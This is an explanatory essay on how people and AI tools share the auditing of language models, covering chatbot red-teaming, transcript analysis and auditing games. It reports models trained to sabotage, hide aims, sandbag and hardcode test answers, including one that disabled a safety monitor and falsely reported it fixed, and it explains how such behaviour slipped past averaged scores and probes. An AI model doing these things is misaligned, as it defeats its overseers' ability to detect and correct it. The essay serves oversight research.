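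An auditor can also start with a hypothesis. One expert remembered research showing that language models handle negation badly, and tested for that. Either way, the auditor needs to know the right answer. A model can write the dozens of sentences, but only somebody who knows that missing a friend's wedding is sad would find the first one surprising.

### Letting a model write the tests

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, a tool based on the observation that people quickly see whether a test is fair but are slow to write new ones. The user picks a topic and supplies a few example tests. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, writes up to 150 similar tests, and AdaTest runs them on the model being audited. The user reviews only the few most likely failures, keeps the fair tests and sorts them into subtopics. GPT-3 then uses those tests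 as examples for the next round.

In one session, AdaTest found that a Microsoft program labeled "I am a racial minority" as negative. It also proposed a test in which "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, which the user rejected because the sentence is plainly negative.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool in which people write the tests themselves, often from templates. Another 24 people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote every test by hand. They always worked by hand first, so practice may explain part of their gain, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it could account for a factor of 2.5 at most.

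These are large effects, but they come from handing over only the writing of tests. The experimenters had already chosen the topics, so the comparison provides little evidence about who should choose them.

Two smaller results bear more directly on that choice, but they support opposite answers. The 24 non-experts, half progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political statements that a moderation program wrongly flagged as toxic. Each tested opinions from both sides. Other people from each side then judged whether they might post the statements representing their side, and they said yes about twice as often when the tester shared their politics. Inside knowledge of a group evidently helped, even though a model did most of the writing.

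The other result comes from a team building a program to spot tasks in emails. The team had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to generate training data to fix them. In an hour with AdaTest, the model's suggestions led two members to failures in topics they had never thought of testing, including sentences like "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck."

### Twenty-six topics and no comparison group

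AdaTest's users could steer GPT-3 only by giving it examples. Rastogi and colleagues wanted people to be able to state a suspicion directly, so their version, AdaTest++, added a box for plain-language requests. It also kept a tree of topics on the screen, with counts of passed and failed tests, and let users mark a result "Not sure". The team watched six experienced researchers look for failures and turned their habits into fill-in-the-blank requests for less experienced users.

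Six employees of a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for bias in a commercial program that labels text by sentiment, and three looked for wrong answers from a chatbot built on GPT-3. Together they found failures in 26 topics.

It is hard to say whether 26 topics is a lot, because nobody did the same job with the original AdaTest, alone, or with a model choosing the topics. The participants found 0.83 failures a minute, which is within the range of 0.6 to 2 in the original tool's trials, but those trials had an easier setup. The number of topics also depends on how finely people sort their failures, and the three participants who looked for bias began with 13 topics the researchers provided. Some of the failures are debatable, such as the chatbot's opinion that the best band is "probably Radiohead".

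The sessions are more useful for showing where people's suspicions come from. At first the chatbot's auditors drew on their own lives. One noticed a child's math textbook nearby and asked the chatbot to do arithmetic. Later they took more ideas from the model's surprising suggestions, such as a question about the drinking age in Texas that the chatbot got wrong. The two participants who created the most topics relied heavily on the model's suggestions.

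Once people had a suspicion, they tended to collect only evidence for it, as Wason's participants did with their number triples. One person asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but not for neutral sentences about Mormons for comparison. Two others didn't save the arithmetic questions that the chatbot answered correctly, so they had no record of where the problem stopped. A model that writes whatever tests a person requests makes it easier to collect one-sided evidence. It could just as easily write tests designed to prove the person wrong.

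### Dividing up a whole audit

Park and colleagues went further and assigned every job in an audit. Their system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, came out of earlier research and 15 meetings with three practitioners over four months:

| Job | Level | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | Assisted | A model suggests messages, and the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Reading the replies and deciding whether to go on | Reserved | Auditor |
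| Spotting failures | Assisted | A model flags them, and the auditor confirms or dismisses each flag |
| Writing the report | Assisted | A model drafts it, and the auditor edits and submits it |
| Grouping reports from many audits | Automated | Model |
| Deciding which failures matter | Reserved | The practitioners responsible for the audited system |

In February 2026, 71 students tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, for example by getting it to recommend something unsafe or invent a product's features. Most had never done this kind of work. Each spent 12 minutes with the three assistants and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the assistants first.

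With help from the assistants, the average auditor's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Across all attempts, 11 of 248 succeeded without help and 51 of 310 succeeded with it. Thirty auditors did better with help and six did worse. The other 35, almost half the group, had no success either way.

Auditors also searched more widely when they were given suggestions. They tried an average of 3.3 of the twelve listed kinds of attack instead of 2.5, and asked about 3.1 categories of product instead of 2.5. The number of failure types they looked for hardly changed, at 2.6 compared with 2.4.

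As a group, the unaided auditors tried every kind of attack and covered every type of failure on the researchers' lists, but some ideas occurred to only two or three people out of 71. A company with that many auditors could manage without the suggestions, but a company with two would probably miss those ideas. Because Park and colleagues drew up both lists, we can't tell from the counts whether anyone, with or without help, thought of a kind of failure that the researchers had overlooked.

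### How suggestions steer people

Of the 71 auditors, 33 used only the model's suggestions, 21 used none and 17 mixed the two. Twenty-four said the suggestions led them to attacks they might not have thought of, while ten thought their own were more creative or effective. Six described anchoring, in which an early example makes later ideas resemble it. "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style," one of them said. Another found the suggestions helpful when they were short of ideas but less useful when they already had a clear one.

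Imitation may have had some benefit, since much of the improvement appeared in messages that auditors wrote themselves. Those messages succeeded 12.9% of the time when help was available, compared with 4.4% in the unaided sessions. The model's suggestions succeeded 19.1% of the time, but the gap between 19.1% and 12.9% could be due to chance.

The auditors may have learned from the suggestions. But they also decided whether an attack had succeeded, and in the assisted sessions a model had flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts. If the flags made them readier to call an attack a success, the messages they wrote themselves would also have appeared to improve. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved help. Until then, if lenient judging is the main distortion, the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% is an upper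 estimate of how much the attacks improved.

An interface can steer people even when no model is making suggestions. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, 60 people looked for gender bias in an image-captioning program. Those who could cover up parts of an image tested particular visual cues, while those who could filter the captions noticed broader differences in the language used for men and women.

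### Labels and drafts that people left alone

Auditors changed very little of what the assistants gave them. Where the model flagged a failure, the auditor's label for the type of failure matched the model's 96% of the time, and the severity matched 81% of the time. Auditors left 150 of the 160 reports they submitted with a drafting assistant available unedited. The reports were longer, with a median of 52 words compared with 16, but one participant admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it".

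The matching labels look odd beside the success counts. Auditors counted only 51 assisted attempts as successes, so at least 224 of the 275 flagged attempts did not succeed. Auditors seem to have left failure labels on many attempts that they didn't think had worked. Someone who read only the labels would conclude that the chatbot fails in almost nine out of ten attempts, but by the auditors' own verdicts it fails in about one in six.

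Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people something to reason with and help that does the reasoning for them. When a model suggests a message, the auditor still has to send it, read the reply and decide what to try next, whereas with a finished label the auditor only chooses whether to object. Fact-checkers who saw a model's verdicts relied on them too much, which fits the same pattern. The auditor could give a verdict before seeing the model's, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, and the record could keep both when they differ.

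### What the records have to contain

Four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online shopping then examined the students' audits. They all wanted to know how often the attacks had worked, where and how badly, but they differed on what to look at next. One turned to privacy, fairness and policy failures, because those would need attention however rare they were. Another started with the most common type of failure and asked whether the model or a missing filter had caused it. A third considered severity before frequency, and the fourth asked who had taken part in the audit and what the label "safety" covered. An automatic ranking would have given all four practitioners the same order.

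They also wanted to rerun successful attacks under the same conditions after a fix. That requires a record of the whole conversation, what it was meant to show, and why the auditor counted it as a failure. Park and colleagues add that the record should include which parts a model wrote, what the auditor changed, and which versions of the models were running. Otherwise, a drop in failures might mean that the chatbot had improved, or only that someone had updated the model that flags them.

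The practitioners did not simply trust the assistants either. They asked when the suggestions had last been updated and whether they were becoming repetitive. One warned that generated messages can "converge upon averages". On that practitioner's team, people first identify the areas of concern and then build large sets of test messages. They would add the model's suggestions to those sets.

### Asking one question of thousands of transcripts

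Sometimes the evidence already exists, but nobody has time to read it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes tests that produced 6,390 records of AI agents at work, many of them over 10,000 words long. Reading a thousand records of that length at 250 words a minute would take more than 600 hours.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that reading a small sample is a poor way to find rare misconduct. If an agent cheats in one run out of 500, a reviewer who reads 50 runs at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no cheating.

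Several tools now let a person ask a question and have a model answer it for every transcript. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, from the research organization Transluce. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model reads each transcript separately to see whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and a later step groups the cases by cause. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the finished report cites the runs behind each claim so a person can check them. With *Transect* (2026), the user supplies categories and definitions, and models label the agent's activities and link each label to its source.

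Writing the question for an audit takes more work than it might seem. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from Transluce notes that people don't agree on what counts as sycophancy, so Docent helps users turn a loose description into a detailed rubric. CAISI (2025) gives three models a grading template with categories and examples, then combines their scores.

UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends starting with a broad question, reading some transcripts by hand, and only then choosing the exact signal to search for. Reading first lets people notice things they didn't expect before they commit to a hypothesis. They then compare a subset of the tool's results with the right answers, using several human judges if the question is subjective. Some searches hardly need a model. For example, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*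 (2026) includes one that finds missing commands by matching a text pattern.

There is still little published evidence. In 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce reports using the tool Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases and the older one in 29%, and Transluce concludes that these time-outs explain the drop. A person asked why the score had fallen, and the tool helped find an explanation that anyone could check by counting time-outs. One success doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong, and most would be harder to check.

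*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared automated searches with human grading. The searches did worse than the human graders, but they were useful for deciding which transcripts people should read. In one case, they flagged an agent that tried and failed to pass a test with a script that returned a fixed answer. Such searches are a reasonable way to find candidates for review, but a clean result applies only to what someone asked the search to look for.

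### People first, then the model's list

None of these studies compared people who proposed suspicions before seeing a model's ideas with people who saw the model's ideas first. The argument for starting with the model's ideas is that many people get stuck. "In a limited time, I cannot think creatively enough," one of the students said, and the experienced testers on the email program team had missed whole topics. A single auditor with an hour would probably do better with a list of suggestions than without one.

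The case for starting with people is that they can't forget the model's suggestions once they've read them. The shop's support staff may know from complaints that customers confuse two similar chargers, which no model could guess from the product pages. If they see a polished list of general risks first, they may never mention it. They can spend ten minutes writing down their worries, and the model can then add whatever they missed.

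This order also has a weakness, since people may become attached to their guesses and pay less attention to the model's. The shop can guard against that by running all the tests on both lists, along with some that could produce evidence against each suspicion. The computer time for a chatbot test costs little, but reading the results takes a person's time, so the harder choice is which failures a person should look at. The four practitioners would each have chosen differently.

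## Can people and automated auditors together find a model's hidden aims?

A model with a hidden aim is harder to audit than the shop's chatbot. It may deny the aim when asked, and it may behave well in a test only because it is hiding the aim. Researchers practice on such models in auditing games, in which one team plants a behavior, another tries to identify it, and the first can check the answer.

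In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that aim. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. People did every part of the audit: they decided what to suspect, searched for it with auditing tools and gave the verdict.

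The result is encouraging, but a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. Teams also differ in skill, and experts are scarce. Anthropic therefore built auditing agents that can play the same game any number of times, and described them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

### Agents play the same game

Anthropic's investigator agent carried out the whole audit by itself. It could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In one investigation, those tools led the agent to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by testing the model.

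The agent found the hidden aim from the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, much as people do in Wason's number puzzle. Anthropic then ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent pool the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

Pooling attempts helped less than it might have. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time. Since Anthropic pooled many attempts, either the attempts tended to fail in the same way or the pooling step sometimes left out a correct answer.

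Three of the four human teams succeeded, but this is weak evidence that people are better. If each team had only had the pooled agents' 42% chance, three or more would still have succeeded about one time in five. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, which could have inflated the agent's score.

Access to the model's internals and training data seems to have mattered a great deal, since Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. An outside auditor who can only chat with a model can't use either method.

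Anthropic's other two agents each left one job to people. With the first, a researcher named a behavior and the agent built a test for it. The tests separated models with the behavior from models without it in 88% of runs, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The second agent chose its own targets and held hundreds of conversations in parallel. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviors, but it also produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a person had to review.

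Nobody knows in advance what there is to find in a real model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on the model's safety tests, describes 30 runs in which an agent looked for anything concerning. In most runs, the agent reported nothing, which could mean that it lacked good hypotheses or that the model had few serious faults.

Anthropic changed the procedure for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Ten agents investigated at once, then a model read their combined findings and proposed ten new directions for ten more agents to follow up. The process ran for 30 rounds in all. According to Anthropic, it found some failures that the company had not seen before. Although models proposed the new directions, they started from the results of an audit that researchers had designed.

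### Clues that an agent fails to use

Four teams and one model are too few to compare auditing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviors. For example, one version always flatters the user, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic.

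Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess, with either a weaker or a stronger version of the training. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, the stronger version cut confessions among the models trained on documents from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

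The agent could always question the model through ordinary chat, and in some runs it had one of three other methods as well. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply, user sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion gives it plain text to continue. In the versions with a helper, a second model wrote many varied inputs, ran them and gave the agent the results.

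| Tools in addition to chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

(Petri is Anthropic's tool for turning short instructions into long test conversations. Steering alters a model's internal activity while it answers.)

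The three techniques achieved surprisingly little without a helper. Agents given plain text completion never used it in two thirds of their runs. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviors that the helper version found reliably. The agents could have obtained the information, but they didn't ask for it often enough or in enough different ways.

A tool could also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, agents questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these runs pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents without Petri almost never raised. The summaries helped agents recognize some behaviors, such as deferring to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri). But agents recognized a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without Petri. The student auditors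 who copied a model's suggestions had a similar problem. Honesty steering did more harm, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

Even an agent with the right clue could miss what it meant. One of the models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool that lists the concepts active inside a model reported the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the truth. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the cheating. Another model became more and more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

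Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easier than thinking of the right one. This supports having people propose the hypotheses, since a programmer might well see "competitive programming" and think of cheating on tests. But no people took part, so nobody knows whether they would have interpreted the clues better than the agent did. A stronger agent might also do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

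Results also varied widely between groups of models, which the averages in the table don't show. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of behaviors in the easiest group, which was trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession. In the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and given the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that tested its tools only on the easiest group would be far too confident in them.

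Some of the planted behaviors may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed, so when an auditor finds nothing in one of these models, the reason may be that its behavior is weak. The main results came from Llama models, which all showed their behaviors more strongly than ordinary Llama did.

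### Two hours with the transcripts

In January 2026, Anthropic tested a division of labor much closer to the usual proposal, in which people supplied the ideas and the verdict and an agent did the search. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the company's usual audit would detect a model that was sabotaging Anthropic's own work.

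The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's codebase, and trained three models from it to commit sabotage. One was trained on examples of blatant damage, such as deleting files. The other two were trained on examples that were meant to be subtle but were sometimes blatant, and one of these was also trained on invented documents that gave Claude a motive. The researchers also included two harmless models, the starting model itself and a version with extra training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

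Petri then tested the models using about 700 seeds, which are short descriptions of scenarios for an agent to act out. People almost certainly came up with the ideas for these seeds, because the sabotage test used the same settings as a real audit, and Anthropic says the seeds for its Opus 4.5 audit came from many person-days of brainstorming among researchers. The researchers had therefore formed their hypotheses in advance, without any of these five models in mind.

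The seeds produced about 2,100 transcripts. If each seed ran three times per model, as in the Opus 4.5 audit, that figure is per model and the total was more than 10,000. Samuel Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. With more than 10,000 transcripts, he would have had less than a second to read each one.

Bowman classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident in identifying each saboteur. He gave the harmless models a less than 50% chance of being saboteurs, but not zero, partly because one of them had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

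In one incriminating transcript, a safety monitor kept running out of memory and crashing. The model stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of warning signs, which left the monitor unable to detect deception, and then reported that the service was fixed. In another, an employee demanded an unauthorized release and the model rightly refused. But in its private reasoning, it described a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was a test. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favor.

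### How averages hid two saboteurs

The agent's own conclusions exposed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. For each model, the agent produced a report and average scores for various kinds of misconduct. The other two saboteurs scored about the same as the harmless models, and the agent's reports didn't identify them as saboteurs.

Yet the agent almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its summaries and scores for individual transcripts. It lost this information only when it combined thousands of them. All five models also misbehaved in erratic ways unrelated to sabotage, which may have made the few serious cases harder to notice.

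Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a saboteur scores 10 out of 10 for misconduct in 20 of its 2,100 transcripts and averages 2 in the rest. Its overall average is

(20 × 10 + 2,080 × 2) ÷ 2,100 ≈ 2.08

A harmless but slightly more erratic model could average 2.1 and look worse. But anyone who sorted the transcripts by score would find the 20 bad ones at the top.

Bowman recovered the evidence by reading high-scoring transcripts. A score for bizarre behavior was especially useful, although it didn't measure sabotage. Average scores can show whether one model misbehaves more than another, but a single transcript of a model disabling a safety monitor matters even if the model behaves well elsewhere.

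*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about safety research done by AI agents: the overall assessment could be overconfident even if the findings behind it are correct. One precaution is to check the original records. When Anthropic reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior during training, models summarized much of it and scored the summaries. People then spent several hours reading the transcripts flagged by this process, along with a small sample of others.

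Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit needed a person, but the game shows only that the automatic report was inadequate. Bowman read selected transcripts, while the agent based its final judgment on averages and summaries. A fairer comparison would give a second model the same high-scoring transcripts and ask for a verdict on each audited model. If it also caught all three saboteurs, the remedy would be to have the auditor read those transcripts first, which a company could automate.

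The harmless models also made the agent's job unusually hard because they misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. Compared with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone.

In other ways the game was easy. Most importantly, nobody had trained these models to hide their sabotage from an audit. They sometimes did obvious damage and sometimes stated their goal outright. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. The result also comes from only one auditor and five models. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time. The transcripts make luck an unlikely explanation, but we can't infer from them how often other auditors would succeed.

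A model that recognized the audit might behave well until it was over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected that something looked like a test or a trick in about 13% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easily audit transcripts can be told apart from real use. Giving the auditing agent real codebases, tools and instructions raised its average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. That is a large improvement, but a model could still notice many differences from real use.

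### When the transcripts look innocent

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game with much better concealment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests. Such a model could hide a dangerous ability from the people deciding whether to release it.

One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. It trained those two so that their deliberate mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, to see whether the auditors would accuse an innocent one. The earlier game by Marks and colleagues had no innocent models, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

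Three or four auditors shared the work with AI tools. The auditors chose the methods and gave the verdicts. They relied heavily on Docent and on agents that compared transcripts, but also read some randomly chosen transcripts themselves. They had 160 person-hours in the first phase and 80 more in the second, when they could also train the models. The table gives their confidence that each model was sandbagging.

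| Model | Sandbagging? | After 160 hours | After 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

They were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing coins would average two and a half. With only five models, a score of one could be bad luck. Their confidence is more worrying. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. (Taylor and colleagues think the auditors exaggerated some of their figures, because the rules for winning demanded at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an innocent model.)

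The automated readers were part of the problem. One agent reported strong evidence that Baobab was sandbagging, though nothing was wrong with Baobab except its odd habits. The agent treated garbled arithmetic as deliberate and a score of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half.

People's expectations also misled them. Yew was a copy of a small, harmless model that the auditors already had for comparison, padded to look larger. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size, so they found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, behavior that would have seemed normal in the smaller model.

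The auditors also set aside a correct warning. Probes trained to detect deception gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless behavior in other models, and the auditors couldn't establish what the probes were detecting. Their caution was reasonable, because without better ways to check a probe, people can't know which of its warnings to believe.

Training was the most useful method. After training on a single correct example of a task, a sandbagging model performed at its full ability on that task. This exposed Cedar in the second phase. Innocent models sometimes improved too, and the auditors remained suspicious of Baobab, which was innocent, after its score rose ten points. The auditors ran out of time before trying the method on Yew or on the one set of tasks where Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that training would probably have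 corrected both verdicts. They recommend it mainly for removing sandbagging, which can be done without deciding whether a model is guilty.

In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the auditors had 40 person-hours. They caught one of two sandbaggers, had moderate suspicions about the other and accused no innocent models. The division of labor was similar in both games, so the difference in results is probably mostly due to the harder models.

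Reading the worst transcripts first, which worked well for Bowman, would not have exposed Cedar, because the auditors found nothing suspicious in any of its transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues expect the same difficulty with sabotage that looks like honest mistakes. Auditors might then have to study a model's average performance over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents do well. Steady underperformance may be visible only in these averages, even though they can hide a few blatant acts.

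### People with assistants, and the assistants alone

None of these games directly compared people with AI help to AI auditors working alone. A newer one did, but its auditors examined research records instead of a model's aims. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert carried out safety experiments, some honestly and some with deliberate flaws. Auditors then had to say which records contained sabotage and find the flaws.

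The 25 human auditors had 90 minutes for each record. They could use AI agents, run new experiments and read two audits by Claude Opus 4.8. The AI auditors could not read those audits or run experiments.

| Auditor | AUROC for spotting sabotage | Planted flaws fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% |

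With ten experiments and one saboteur, the differences between people and models could be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that adding a person improved the audits. People and models performed more similarly in *Auditing Sabotage Bench*, an earlier test on research code. *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases*, a post about that test, reports an AUROC of 0.68 for people with AI help and 0.77 for the best model. The people found the sabotage within five guesses 54% of the time, and that model 53%.

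People and models found different flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two that no person had even partly noticed, while people fully identified one that every model had missed. Combining audits within each group also raised scores. With half credit for partial answers, people scored 21.9% individually and 47.0% when the answers of all three to six people who audited the same record were combined. Fable 5.1's score rose from 37.1% with one audit per record to 45.5% with two. Even so, 13 of the 33 flaws were not fully identified by any person or model.

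These pooled scores count a flaw as found if it appears in any report, so they reflect what an audit would achieve only if someone can pick out the right diagnoses. That may be difficult, because people often gave a correct diagnosis little weight and listed wrong ones beside it. Anthropic's pooled investigators may also have lost right answers when sorting through their findings, and the saboteur audit's final reports certainly lost evidence at that stage. Bowman sorted the findings well for three models that weren't hiding, but no one has measured how well people or models do this when a model conceals itself effectively.

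## How can a division of labor be tested before it is relied on?

A company can test a division of oversight on cases where it already knows the answers. Suppose it plans to have engineers list the faults they suspect in each code change, have a model search for those and any others, and have the engineers judge what the model reports. Before relying on this plan for its payment system, the company should find out how many known faults the plan catches.

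### Four arrangements on the same cases

The plan has to compete with three simpler arrangements:

| Arrangement | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | To see whether the model helps |
| Model alone | To see whether the engineer adds anything |
| Open consultancy, in which an engineer questions the coding agent about its own work | To see whether the plan beats simply asking |
| The proposed plan | |

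Engineers who know the system's history plant faults in some past changes and leave others unaltered, so that the test measures both missed errors and false alarms. Other engineers review the changes. The shop assigns these reviewers to arrangements at random, allows the same number of human hours for each arrangement that involves people, and never shows anyone the same change twice.

The shop should then repeat the test with models instructed to mislead. It can tell the coding agent to hide the faults, for example by reporting tests that it never ran. It should also tell the searching model to leave out some of what it finds, because the plan depends on that model's honesty in a way that an engineer working alone would not.

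A convincing test requires more faults than most companies would expect. If the plan really catches 70% of faults and the best alternative catches 60%, the shop needs about 350 faults in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 35 faults in each, the shop would probably detect only a difference of about 30 points or more.

### Whether lying pays

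The repeated test also shows how much a model gains by telling the truth. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, run each question twice, with a model arguing for the true answer once and for the false answer once. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the model's answer. Their measure, the agent score difference, is

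log(probability when the model is truthful) − log(probability when it lies)

If the judge gives a truthful model 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those scores is about 0.29. A difference of zero means that lying works as well as telling the truth.

A judge can be accurate even when a protocol has this problem. Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. In a trial on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be accurate. But the agent score difference would be zero, because the judge would believe a wrong answer just as readily.

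They tried the measure on 100 of these problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table uses a version of the score that works out to twice the gap between the two probabilities, so the maximum is 2:

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with an assigned answer | 0.28 to 0.37 |

(For the judge alone, the score is what a model would gain by backing the answer the judge already favored.)

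Debate did best, but its lead over the unaided judge was only about eight percentage points of probability. The low scores for consultancy suggest that questioning a persuasive model can be worse than only reading its argument. But the consultants also had different instructions, with persuading the judge as their only goal, so the questioning may not fully explain the low scores.

The models in this experiment lied because someone told them to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might lie differently. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying was well rewarded. Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst scores too, since one piece of vulnerable code could be enough to cause a disaster. The shop could list every planted fault for which the engineers believed the misleading agent at least as much as the honest one.

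### Setting a pass mark

The shop will want to adjust its plan during the trial, for example by changing how confident the model must be before a case skips human review. It must then freeze the plan and test it on new cases, as Chatrath and colleagues do.

They also require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the target. Suppose the shop wants the right verdict on 95% of changes and gets it on 385 of 400 new ones, or 96.3%. The lower bound at 95% confidence is about 94.3%, so the plan has not passed. If the shop then adjusts the plan, it has to test the new version on another set of new changes. Running the same 400 changes several times doesn't enlarge the test. If many changes come from one project, the shop has to treat the project as the unit when calculating the interval, because those changes may share the same weakness.

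Sometimes nobody has measured how well people do on the cases they will receive. Chatrath and colleagues then work out how good the reviewers would have to be for the plan to pass. Suppose the model decides 80% of the changes and is right about 97% of those. To reach 95% overall, the engineers must be right about at least

(95 − 0.8 × 97) ÷ 0.2 = 87%

of the rest, before any allowance for chance. That is a lot to ask on cases chosen for being difficult. Unaided people fell well short of it on the doubtful sentences in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

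### What 300 outputs can show

Planted faults show how often reviewers catch known problems, but they can't show how common problems are in ordinary work. For that, someone has to read real outputs. If an engineer reads n outputs chosen at random and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad outputs is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If an engineer reads 300 random outputs and finds no bad ones, the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad outputs is about 1%. That may be low enough for product descriptions, but it isn't for refunds. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one. The engineer would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours instead of 25.

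Reading the outputs that a model scores as most suspicious finds rare cases much faster than reading random ones, but it doesn't show how common they are. Samuel Bowman used this method to catch saboteurs that average scores had missed. Suppose an engineer reads the 300 highest-scored outputs out of 100,000 and finds 60 bad ones. The rest could still contain two more or two thousand. If the engineer also reads 300 random outputs from the rest and finds nothing, the total is probably between 60 and about 1,050. That range is wide, but the engineer now has 60 faults to fix and a likely upper limit on the number missed.

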